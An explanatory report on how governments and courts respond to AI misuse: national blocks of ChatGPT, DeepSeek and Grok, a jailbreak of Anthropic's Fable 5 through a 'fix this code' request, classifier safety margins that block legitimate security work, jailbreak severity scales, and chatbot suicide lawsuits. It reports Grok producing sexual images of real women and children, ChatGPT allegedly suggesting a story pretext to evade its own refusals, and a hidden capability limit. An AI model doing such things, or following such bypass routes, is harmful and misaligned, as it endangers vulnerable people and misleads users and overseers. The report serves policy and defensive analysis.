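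OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy and offering to cooperate, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. In April, the Garante published its terms for lifting the order and gave the company until the end of the month to meet them (Garante Privacy, *ChatGPT*, 2023). The terms required OpenAI, among other things, to let people object to training on their data and to ask users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April.

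The Garante's full investigation took another year and a half and ended in November 2024 with a €15 million fine for OpenAI. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court annulled the fine on one procedural ground, without finding that OpenAI had respected Italians' privacy. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains that, under the GDPR, a company with a main office in the EU answers chiefly to the authority in the country where that office is, and that OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024, before the Garante reached its decision.

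The judgment makes it harder for the Garante to repeat what it did in 2023, when OpenAI had no EU office and any national authority could act against it. If the company is based in Ireland, the Garante would normally have to use the GDPR's urgency procedure, which limits national measures to three months.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had no EU office when Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent it questions on 28 January 2025. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores and was not subject to the GDPR. Officials found that registered users could still log in on the website, and on 30 January the Garante imposed a "definitive" limitation on DeepSeek's data processing, although it had not finished investigating. Anyone could have verified remotely most of the breaches listed in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento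 del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). For example, the privacy policy was only in English and did not give a legal ground for each use of data, and DeepSeek stored the data in China.

The order covers DeepSeek's service but not its open-weight models, so an Italian company could keep running the same model on its own servers. This makes sense for privacy, because the data would then stay out of China.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission took a milder measure, pausing downloads of DeepSeek's apps from Korean app stores on 15 February 2025 while the company worked with officials (Associated Press, *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns*, 2025). The website stayed open (ThaiCERT, *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns*, 2025). In April, the commission found that DeepSeek had transferred users'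 data and prompts without permission. The company accepted some of the commission's recommendations and published a privacy policy in Korean, and downloads resumed on 28 April (Asia Business Daily, *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*).

### Grok and the fake sexual images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. According to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok AI*, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December 2025, and users began asking the chatbot to undress women and children in real photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. On 8 January, xAI limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers.

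On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Its communications ministry used a 2020 regulation on private operators of online services, according to RRI's *Indonesia Stops Grok AI Over Obscene Content*. Officials had concluded from an initial review that Grok lacked adequate settings to prevent pornography based on real photos (Literasi Hukum's *Komdigi temporarily suspends access to Grok on X*).

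Malaysia's communications commission wrote to X and xAI on 3 January and again on 8 January, demanding technical protections. Its notices cited section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which bans obscene content online. Bernama, Malaysia's state news agency, reports that X's replies dealt mainly with how users report bad content. The commission objected that X had not addressed the "inherent risks" of Grok's design and operation. The objection is sensible, because a victim can report a picture only after someone has made it. The commission blocked Grok on 11 January. The Philippines also blocked it in mid-January, for less than a week.

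X then stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. It also promised to block users from generating such images where they are illegal, according to a news report republished by LexisNexis. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X confirmed in a meeting that the safeguards were in place (Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026)). Indonesia waited for a written commitment with concrete steps (MARKETECH APAC's *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* (2026)), then allowed the service to resume under supervision around 1 February.

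The blocks were probably only part of the reason for these changes. xAI introduced the first restriction two days before Indonesia acted, and X made the larger changes while several other governments were also investigating. Indonesia kept its block for about two weeks after that, and seems to have gained mainly a written commitment it could verify later.

### Slower powers in London and Brussels

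Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January, two days after Malaysia's first notice, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom (2026)). Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but to block a service it has to ask a court for "business disruption measures". The court can order payment companies and advertisers to stop dealing with a platform, or internet providers to block access to it.

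*Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee from the head of Ofcom's online safety work (Griffiths, 2026), explains why this takes so long. Ofcom can apply to the court only while a breach continues. The court can make an interim order before the investigation ends, but Ofcom must show that the company is probably breaking the law, which in practice takes about as much evidence as a full order. Griffiths suggests that a suspected breach should be enough in urgent cases, or that Parliament could let Ofcom order temporary action itself. Fines have been a weak substitute so far, since most of the companies Ofcom has fined are small and based abroad. By October, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines totalling more than £7 million on 11 providers, two of which had paid a combined £135,000.

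Ofcom said in February that the Act also limits its ability to investigate images made by standalone chatbots, so its case covers the spread of images on X but not xAI (MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law* (2026)). On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

The European Commission opened its own case against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act. Article 70 of the Act lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases if the platform appears to have broken the law. Law Society Gazette's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026) reports that the Commission said it might use this power "in the absence of meaningful adjustments" to X. X had already announced its main changes by then, which made urgency harder to argue. Vergnolle still treated the case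 as undecided on 3 December 2026, the week a new EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

Once the Commission opens a case, national regulators lose their power to enforce the Digital Services Act against the same suspected breaches (IT-Online reprints the announcement). Cutting off access to a whole platform requires an order from a national court, normally for four weeks at a time. The court can do so only if other measures have failed and the infringement involves a crime that threatens people's life or safety.

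### Speed, compliance and ways round a block

Privacy law produced the fastest order, but Malaysia's content regulator was only six days slower. Speed seems to depend less on the subject of the law than on who can give the order and what they have to prove. The Garante and the two Asian authorities could act before finishing their inquiries, while Ofcom has to persuade a judge. The Garante also had simpler facts to establish. An official can see within minutes that a privacy policy has no Italian version, but showing that a platform assessed its risks badly can take months of reading internal documents.

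Most of the companies changed their service and came back. OpenAI left Italy for four weeks while it met the Garante's terms, and X changed Grok for users everywhere. DeepSeek faced similar complaints in two countries. It denied that EU law applied to it, but it negotiated with the Korean commission. The commission had left the website running and offered a clear way back into the app stores, which may have made cooperation more attractive.

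People can often get round a national block with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their location, as GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek* points out. The best evidence on how many do so comes from Italy's ChatGPT block. In a 2023 paper, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries and found that the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Data on Google searches and the anonymity network Tor also showed a clear rise in the use of tools for evading blocks. In January 2026, *The Guardian* reported that people in Malaysia and Indonesia could still reach Grok after those countries blocked it.

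Such leaks matter little if an authority wants to protect most people's data or discourage casual abuse, but much more if it wants to keep a hacking tool from a few skilled attackers, who are the most likely to know how to use a VPN. Users couldn't get around the US order of June 2026 with a VPN, because Anthropic switched its models off for everyone.

### Whether the authorities asked about testing

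None of the grounds in the Garante's DeepSeek order concern how the model behaves, so even excellent safety tests would not have helped the company. Malaysia and Indonesia did consider safeguards, and both judged Grok's inadequate. But the Malaysian commission based its view on X's replies and did not require a particular test or a maximum failure rate.

The Digital Services Act requires a very large platform to assess the risks of a new function before launch if it could critically affect the platform's risk profile. The Commission is investigating whether X did this for Grok and submitted the report (European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026)). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Because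 X writes these reports itself, it can leave out the product that most needs testing.

China has the most specific testing rules. Its interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a provider to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities if its service is open to the public and could influence opinion. Under the measures, officials can order a provider to correct a problem, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. They can also have foreign services blocked.

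A Chinese technical document from 2024 sets the pass marks for testing AI models. The provider draws 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of forbidden test questions and no more than 5% of legitimate ones. The last requirement is useful because it stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything. But unacceptable content includes attacks on the socialist system as well as incitement to violence, so the test partly measures political obedience.

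## How is it decided whether a request to a model is misuse?

China's refusal test works because officials have already sorted the test questions into forbidden and legitimate ones. Nobody had classified the request that led to the US order of June 2026, and Anthropic and the Trump administration disagreed about whether it was legitimate.

### A request to fix some code

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, to read the Amazon researchers' report. She describes their test in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 and two other Claude models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when the researchers asked it to fix the code. They then turned its output into scripts that test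 whether the patches work, which took several manual steps. Anthropic adds that in one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Moussouris says defenders do this every day and that it is not a bypass. But Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could submit somebody else's code and learn from the patch where the weakness is.

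Anthropic later tested weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

Officials took the bypass more seriously because they focused more on the barrier between the public and Mythos's hacking abilities than on this particular output. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon's report reached officials as proof that researchers had accessed parts of Mythos that threaten national security. Sacks, quoted by Rozenshtein, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials could reasonably wonder what other requests would get past the safeguards if a small change of wording had done so once.

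Anthropic's comparison doesn't fully resolve that worry. The flaws in the test were known or planted, and Anthropic called them relatively simple. Because every model tested found them, the test could not show whether the same wording would also have let Fable 5 find difficult flaws that no other model can. The comparison is good evidence that Amazon's results gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence that the technique could not have given them anything new. The government has published no results of its own to show that it could.

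### Who decides, and by what rule

The developer decides first, starting from its usage policy, which lists the purposes for which customers may not use the model. Anthropic's policy forbids breaking into computer systems but allows people to look for flaws with the owner's consent. US computer-crime law similarly punishes access without authorisation. However, a prompt rarely proves consent. It can show that a user wants to break into a mail server, but not whether the server's owner has hired that user to try.

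Automatic safeguards can't determine the purpose of a request, so they classify it by the kind of task. After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published the four classes it uses to sort security requests. "Dual use" means useful for both attack and defence.

| Class | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
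| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Secure coding, fixing simple or known flaws, analysing malware | Allow |

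The June request falls into three of these classes. Fixing known flaws is benign, finding flaws that GPT-5.5 can also find is low-risk, and writing an exploit is high-risk. Anthropic described everything in the report as routine defensive work. That is a little too favorable, since its own table classes exploit writing as high-risk, though an exploit that Haiku 4.5 can write is hardly dangerous.

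Anthropic enforces these classes with trained refusals and classifiers. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic also keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. This review can catch someone who splits a job into innocent-looking pieces, but only after the model has answered some of them.

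Under vetted access, the developer checks the person instead of the prompt. Approved partners in Project Glasswing use Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic said at launch that it would let other security organisations apply. Vetting is the best available answer to the problem of consent, because a company can verify an employer and a professional record once instead of guessing each time. It works much less well for people without institutional backing. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris predicts that most of the organisations that need the help will never qualify. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may have only that software to show a vetting team.

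### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic's classifier blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin". This catches more attacks and also keeps some jailbreaks from reaching dangerous tasks, because a user who gets only slightly past the classifier reaches the harmless tasks in the margin.

At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average includes people planning holidays or writing letters, and security professionals had much more trouble with the safeguards. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, as saying that the model refused even to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking for "secure code" triggered the safeguards, although Anthropic classes secure coding as benign.

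A good classifier can still block mostly innocent people when malicious requests are rare. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 security requests, 1,000 of them (0.1%) malicious, and the classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the others. It would block 990 malicious requests and 49,950 innocent ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
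| Blocked | 990 | 49,950 | 50,940 |
| Answered | 10 | 949,050 | 949,060 |

Only about 2% of the blocked requests are malicious (990 out of 50,940), because harmless requests outnumber malicious ones by 999 to 1. A developer that banned every user after one block would nearly always ban the wrong person. Counting repeated blocks is of limited help, since an honest penetration tester also sets off the classifier repeatedly. People could read the blocked requests, but at five minutes each that would take 4,245 hours, or about two years of work for one person.

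If the developer narrows the margin so that the classifier catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks only 1% of harmless ones, it will block 39,960 fewer harmless requests and let through 40 more malicious ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the senders of those 40 could do with the answers. It obviously is if they get a summary of a public tutorial, but probably isn't if one of them gets a working attack on a hospital network. The acceptable error rate therefore depends on how capable the model is, and Anthropic had a reason to make Fable 5's margin wider than those of its earlier models.

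After the June order, Anthropic in effect widened the range of blocked requests again. Its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had warned that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defence, and she calls the result "friendly fire". Blocked requests fall back to Opus 4.8, so a wrongly blocked user gets a weaker answer instead of none. But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the flaws in Amazon's report, so the new classifier can make a real difference only for flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss.

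### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how far past the classifiers they reach:

- A minor jailbreak gets a blocked answer that was probably harmless, from inside the safety margin.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them, so that the user can work with the model as if it had no safeguards.

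Anthropic grades the June bypass as minor. It also said in June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though the UK AI Security Institute had "made progress towards one" in a short test. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes that progress sound more substantial. Citing Anthropic's documentation, it reports that within hours the institute had a jailbreak that worked for single exchanges, and within days had extended it to longer, multi-step tasks. Whether a jailbreak counts as universal depends on how many tasks the definition requires it to unlock, and the developer currently sets that definition.

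Even a universal jailbreak cannot automatically justify taking a model offline, unless the authorities are prepared to do without most frontier models. The UK institute found one for GPT-5.5 in six hours. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mention another for OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol and report that one of them did research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved in June that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. Since no model can be made impossible to bypass, officials need a way to tell a bad jailbreak from a trivial one.

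### A severity scale, and the June case on it

In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four measures and adds up the scores. Anthropic has not published a score for the June bypass, but the public facts allow a rough one.

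| Measure | What it asks | The June bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Zero on Anthropic's tests, since weaker models did the same work |
| Breadth | How many different targets and kinds of attack does it work on? | Probably middling, since it worked on several flaws but mainly for finding and patching them |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the technique into an attack? | Mixed, with a very simple request but several manual steps afterwards |
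| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | High, since any programmer might stumble on it and the press soon described it |

A zero for capability gain ends the scoring regardless of the other three measures, so the June bypass comes out as CJS-0. If an assessor gave it even one point for capability gain, the other measures would count too, and the rating could easily be a level or two higher. The whole disagreement between Anthropic and the government is therefore about the capability gain score, for which the evidence is a test on simple flaws.

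Anthropic illustrates the first measure with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from the other end of the scale, where a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4.

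Assessors may raise the calculated level but never lower it. They may raise it if, for example, a jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to patch. This is awkward for Anthropic because Moussouris, the reviewer it chose, said almost the same thing about the June bypass. She meant it as a reason to leave the behaviour alone, but under the draft it can be a reason to raise the level. The draft leaves it unclear whether an assessor may raise a finding that has already stopped at zero.

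The first measure follows the incremental-risk view that Hoefer describes, in which danger depends on what other tools can already do. An odd side effect is that a failure of Anthropic's safeguards scores lower when other developers' safeguards are worse.

0DIN, which runs a programme for reporting AI flaws, scores the same factor in the opposite direction. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases up to four of ten points on the share of developers and models that a technique affects, so a technique that works on every model is rated as more serious than one that works on a single model. Both approaches are defensible, because a technique that works against every developer's models is a bigger problem for the industry but a poor reason to single out one company's product.

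CNAS proposes that the government score jailbreaks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the NSA would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and judge it on four measures. Three of these roughly match Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, is whether the jailbreak keeps working beyond a single exchange, in long tasks that the model performs by itself. Depth is a useful addition because an attacker who has to start again after every answer will not complete a complicated break-in quickly.

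Resilient Cyber's criticism comes from experience with CVSS, the scale from 0 to 10 that security teams have used for nearly two decades to rate software flaws. Many organisations fixed the flaws with the highest scores first, although the score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach it. The draft jailbreak scale has a similar gap because it does not account for where the model is running. A jailbreak that is a nuisance in a shop's customer-service chatbot is an emergency in an agent that can change a bank's live systems. Resilient Cyber would rather see the work move to OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards and is already developing a broader AI scoring system. Resilient Cyber's author helped found that scoring project and admits the bias.

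In late November, Anthropic's page still called the framework an "early draft", and no later version seems to have appeared.

### Developers grading their own failures

A company that scores jailbreaks of its own product has an interest in low scores. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have encountered this problem when reporting jailbreaks. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many of the leading developers, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the developers still dispute how severe its findings are and decide alone when to fix them. Barton-Cooper once sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

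Anthropic's own record is mixed. In its reward programme for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, Anthropic decides which results qualify for payment under its "sole criteria and discretion", using an internal rubric, and participants need permission to publish even repaired flaws. In the week of Fable 5's launch, an outside hacker announced a jailbreak and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic may well have been right, but it was judging a claim about its own model. The programme it opened after the June order, for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, is considerably better because anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic.

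A published scale also makes self-grading harder to abuse, because outsiders can recalculate the score. The rule against lowering the total helps too, but a developer that wants a low result can still award a zero for capability gain at the start. The capability-gain score therefore most needs an independent check, and in June it got only a partial one. Moussouris agreed with Anthropic that other models would find the same bugs, but Anthropic had picked her. The security professionals' open letter made a similar argument, but its signatories may not have read the report, since Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, but that finding covers the safeguards as a whole and doesn't establish how much capability this bypass provided.

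The objection to developers doing their own grading is sound, but it concerns who assigns the scores and gives no reason to go without a scale. Nor does it follow that the government should do the grading alone. Kahn relays an Axios report in which an unnamed official complained that Anthropic had consulted a "radical Democrat", meaning Moussouris, though her politics have no bearing on whether Haiku 4.5 can write the exploit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting an independent expert hear appeals against a developer's score. Senior managers would have to sign off any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would publish how often that happens. In the longer run, they want an outside clearing house to receive and grade reports, as the CERT Coordination Center has done for software flaws since 1988.

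### What a blocked or banned user can do

Users can contest a restriction only if they know about it. They find out when Fable 5 blocks a request, but *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic also launched the model with a hidden limit on its usefulness for AI research. The company dropped the policy within a day or so after researchers accused it of "secret sabotage".

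Users have no real way to appeal a single block. Anthropic invites comments on its cybersecurity safeguards by email, which may improve the next classifier but won't help the user finish the blocked work. Most people will reword the request and try again. The Amazon researchers did the same, and a monitoring system may have trouble telling a frustrated defender from someone probing for a jailbreak.

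Anthropic and OpenAI let banned users ask for a review, but each company decides appeals against its own bans. In the United States, a user's rights come mostly from the contract, which developers write so that they can suspend anyone they suspect of breaking the usage policy. A business customer with a negotiated agreement may have stronger rights.

European users have somewhat more ways to challenge a decision. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a person can demand human review of a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. A single blocked prompt would hardly qualify, but a ban that deprives a freelance programmer of their main tool might. The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give reasons when they suspend an account over content that breaks their terms, and gives users of online platforms access to an outside dispute body. But lawmakers wrote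 those rules with social networks in mind, and it is unsettled how far they cover a chatbot whose users publish nothing.

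## How do courts treat a developer's defence that the user misused the model?

Developers decide which requests break their usage policies, but they don't control how a court treats misuse once someone is hurt and sues. Judges and juries ask whether the developer should have expected the misuse, and a written ban on it can be evidence that the developer did expect it.

### Misuse that a maker should have expected

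Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and the details vary by state. In most states, a maker has to design for foreseeable uses of its product, including some misuses. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, treats misuse as relevant to whether the product was defective, whether the defect caused the harm, and how much the user is to blame. *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, a practice guide by Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), likewise lists foreseeable misuse among the things courts consider when they assess a design.

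In California, where families have brought many of the suits against OpenAI, misuse is an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim if the defendant proves it. Under the state's standard jury instruction, the maker must prove that the misuse was so "highly extraordinary" that it was not reasonably foreseeable and should count as the sole cause of the harm. A maker that can't prove this may still persuade the jury that the user was partly to blame, which reduces the award by the user's share of the fault.

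Misuse can be foreseeable even when it is illegal and foolish. In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a man who had been drinking drove a Mercury Cougar at more than 100 miles per hour until a tyre came apart. A federal appeals court held Ford liable for not adequately warning buyers that the tyres were unsafe at such speeds. Ford had built a car that could go that fast and marketed it to young drivers, so it should have expected some of them to drive it that fast.

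For chatbots, the success of this defence depends largely on how generally the court describes the misuse. Courts usually ask whether the developer could have foreseen the general kind of harm, which favours claimants. It was easy to predict that some teenagers would ask about suicide and reword the question after a refusal, even if nobody at OpenAI could have predicted a particular teenager's messages. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 already described tests for advice on self-harm. In October 2025, the company estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The defence is more likely to succeed when an attacker invents a new way past strong safeguards.

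The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" before anyone is hurt, whereas American courts consider foreseeability after an injury, to decide who is liable. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends on the provider's advertising as well as its instructions. A company that advertises a chatbot as a companion for lonely people therefore could not make emotional reliance count as misuse by forbidding it in the manual. The Act's definition of misuse does not itself give an injured person a claim to compensation, which the EU's new Product Liability Directive covers separately.

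### Why breaking the terms of use does not settle the matter

Terms of use are a contract between the developer and the user. Someone the user injures never agreed to them, and California generally lets minors cancel their contracts. A seller also normally cannot use a contract to escape liability to a consumer for bodily injury from a defective product.

The terms of use can still help a developer in court. A clear prohibition can serve as a warning, and a user who deliberately ignores it may bear more of the blame. How much it helps depends on how the developer enforced it. A rule against users under 13 helps little if the company never checks anyone's age, and so does a ban on discussing self-harm if the product keeps responding on the subject.

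### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they claim defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, and a violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

The parents allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to one week so that it could launch before a Google event. They also allege that OpenAI loosened the model's rules on suicide before he died, and that its monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but nobody ended the conversations. Adam got past some refusals by saying he was writing a story, an excuse his parents say ChatGPT had suggested to him.

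In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI attributed Adam Raine's death, to the extent that anything caused it, to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*). PC Gamer reports that OpenAI relied on its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management (2025)). Defence lawyers routinely list every possible defence in an answer because a defendant can lose any it omits, so the list is weak evidence of which defences OpenAI will stress at trial.

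OpenAI's claim that the use was unforeseeable looks like the weakest part of its misuse defence. The company had a policy on self-harm, software to detect it and trained responses to it, so it plainly expected some users to raise the subject. On the day the family sued, OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

OpenAI has a stronger argument about causation. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it. The messages directing him to help may persuade a jury that OpenAI took some care, but they make it harder to argue that the danger was hidden from the company. An older line of California cases also helps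 OpenAI. Under those cases, suicide breaks the chain of causation in a negligence claim unless the defendant's conduct caused an impulse the person could not control. The parents can reply that those cases did not involve a product that discussed the plan with the person who died.

In deciding whether Adam was partly at fault, a jury would compare him with a careful 16-year-old, not a careful adult. When a psychiatric patient self-harms, some courts refuse to reduce the award against the hospital for the patient's own fault, because preventing self-harm was the hospital's job. OpenAI is not a hospital, but the parents could argue that the same reasoning applies once a company has detected the danger and chosen to continue the conversation.

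No reports of a ruling on the misuse defence had appeared by early December 2026. In February, a California court put twelve cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*, before one judge to be handled together (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) also paused challenges to the complaints. By August, Judge Ethan Schulman had approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

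### Garcia and the "product" question

The product rules on misuse apply only if a chatbot is a product. In the Florida case *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the judge declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech and also had to decide whether the Character.AI app was a product. Product liability traditionally covers physical things and excludes ideas, so a reader who follows bad advice in a book generally can't sue the publisher for product liability.

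In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway treated the app as a product for claims about alleged defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's summary of the ruling. Megan Garcia had complained, for example, that the company did not verify users' ages, a design choice that can be judged without judging anything the chatbot said. Plaintiffs have used the same approach against social media companies, challenging the platforms' features rather than other people's posts, as Ulmer and colleagues describe.

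The distinction is harder to apply to a language model than to a social network. If a chatbot agrees too readily with a suicidal user, the complaint concerns its words, but those words come from training that the developer designed. Conway was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she did not have to work this out in detail. She did not rule on misuse either.

Conway refused to let the company appeal immediately, and the case ended before trial. Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle it and several similar suits, Nolan reported in January 2026 (*Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). According to Legal Newsline, Conway dismissed the case on 7 January 2026, and few details of the settlement became public. Her earlier ruling does not bind other courts, and Google still contests the point. In May 2026, it asked a court to dismiss a father's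 suit over his son's suicide, arguing that product liability does not suit a chatbot's changing answers (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026).

If Google wins that argument, the father could still bring a negligence claim, which doesn't require a chatbot to be a product. Foreseeability matters in negligence too, so a developer that defeats the product claim still has to address the question of misuse.

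### How a jury divided the blame in Benavides v. Tesla

A jury has reached a verdict on the misuse of a driver-assistance system, though none seems to have done so yet on the misuse of a chatbot. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and looked for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)).

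McGee had plainly misused the system, since Tesla told drivers to keep paying attention. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have designed for inattentive drivers. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), they said Tesla had not restricted Autopilot to the roads it was meant for, had monitored drivers' attention poorly and had given the system a misleading name.

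In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the jury set compensation at $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owed a third of that $129 million, about $43 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which the jury imposed on Tesla alone.

A driver who sued over his own injuries would have done much worse. Marquette University Law School points out that, with the same split of fault, he would have collected nothing in most states, because they bar claimants who bear most of the blame. California is an exception and only reduces the award. Suppose a chatbot contributes to an injury worth $10 million, and a jury divides the fault as it did in *Benavides*:

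| Who sues the developer | Rule in the state | What the developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Fault only reduces the award | $3.3 million |
| The user | Claimants mostly at fault get nothing | Nothing |
| A blameless victim | Each wrongdoer pays its own share | $3.3 million |
| A blameless victim | Victim may collect everything from one wrongdoer | Up to $10 million |

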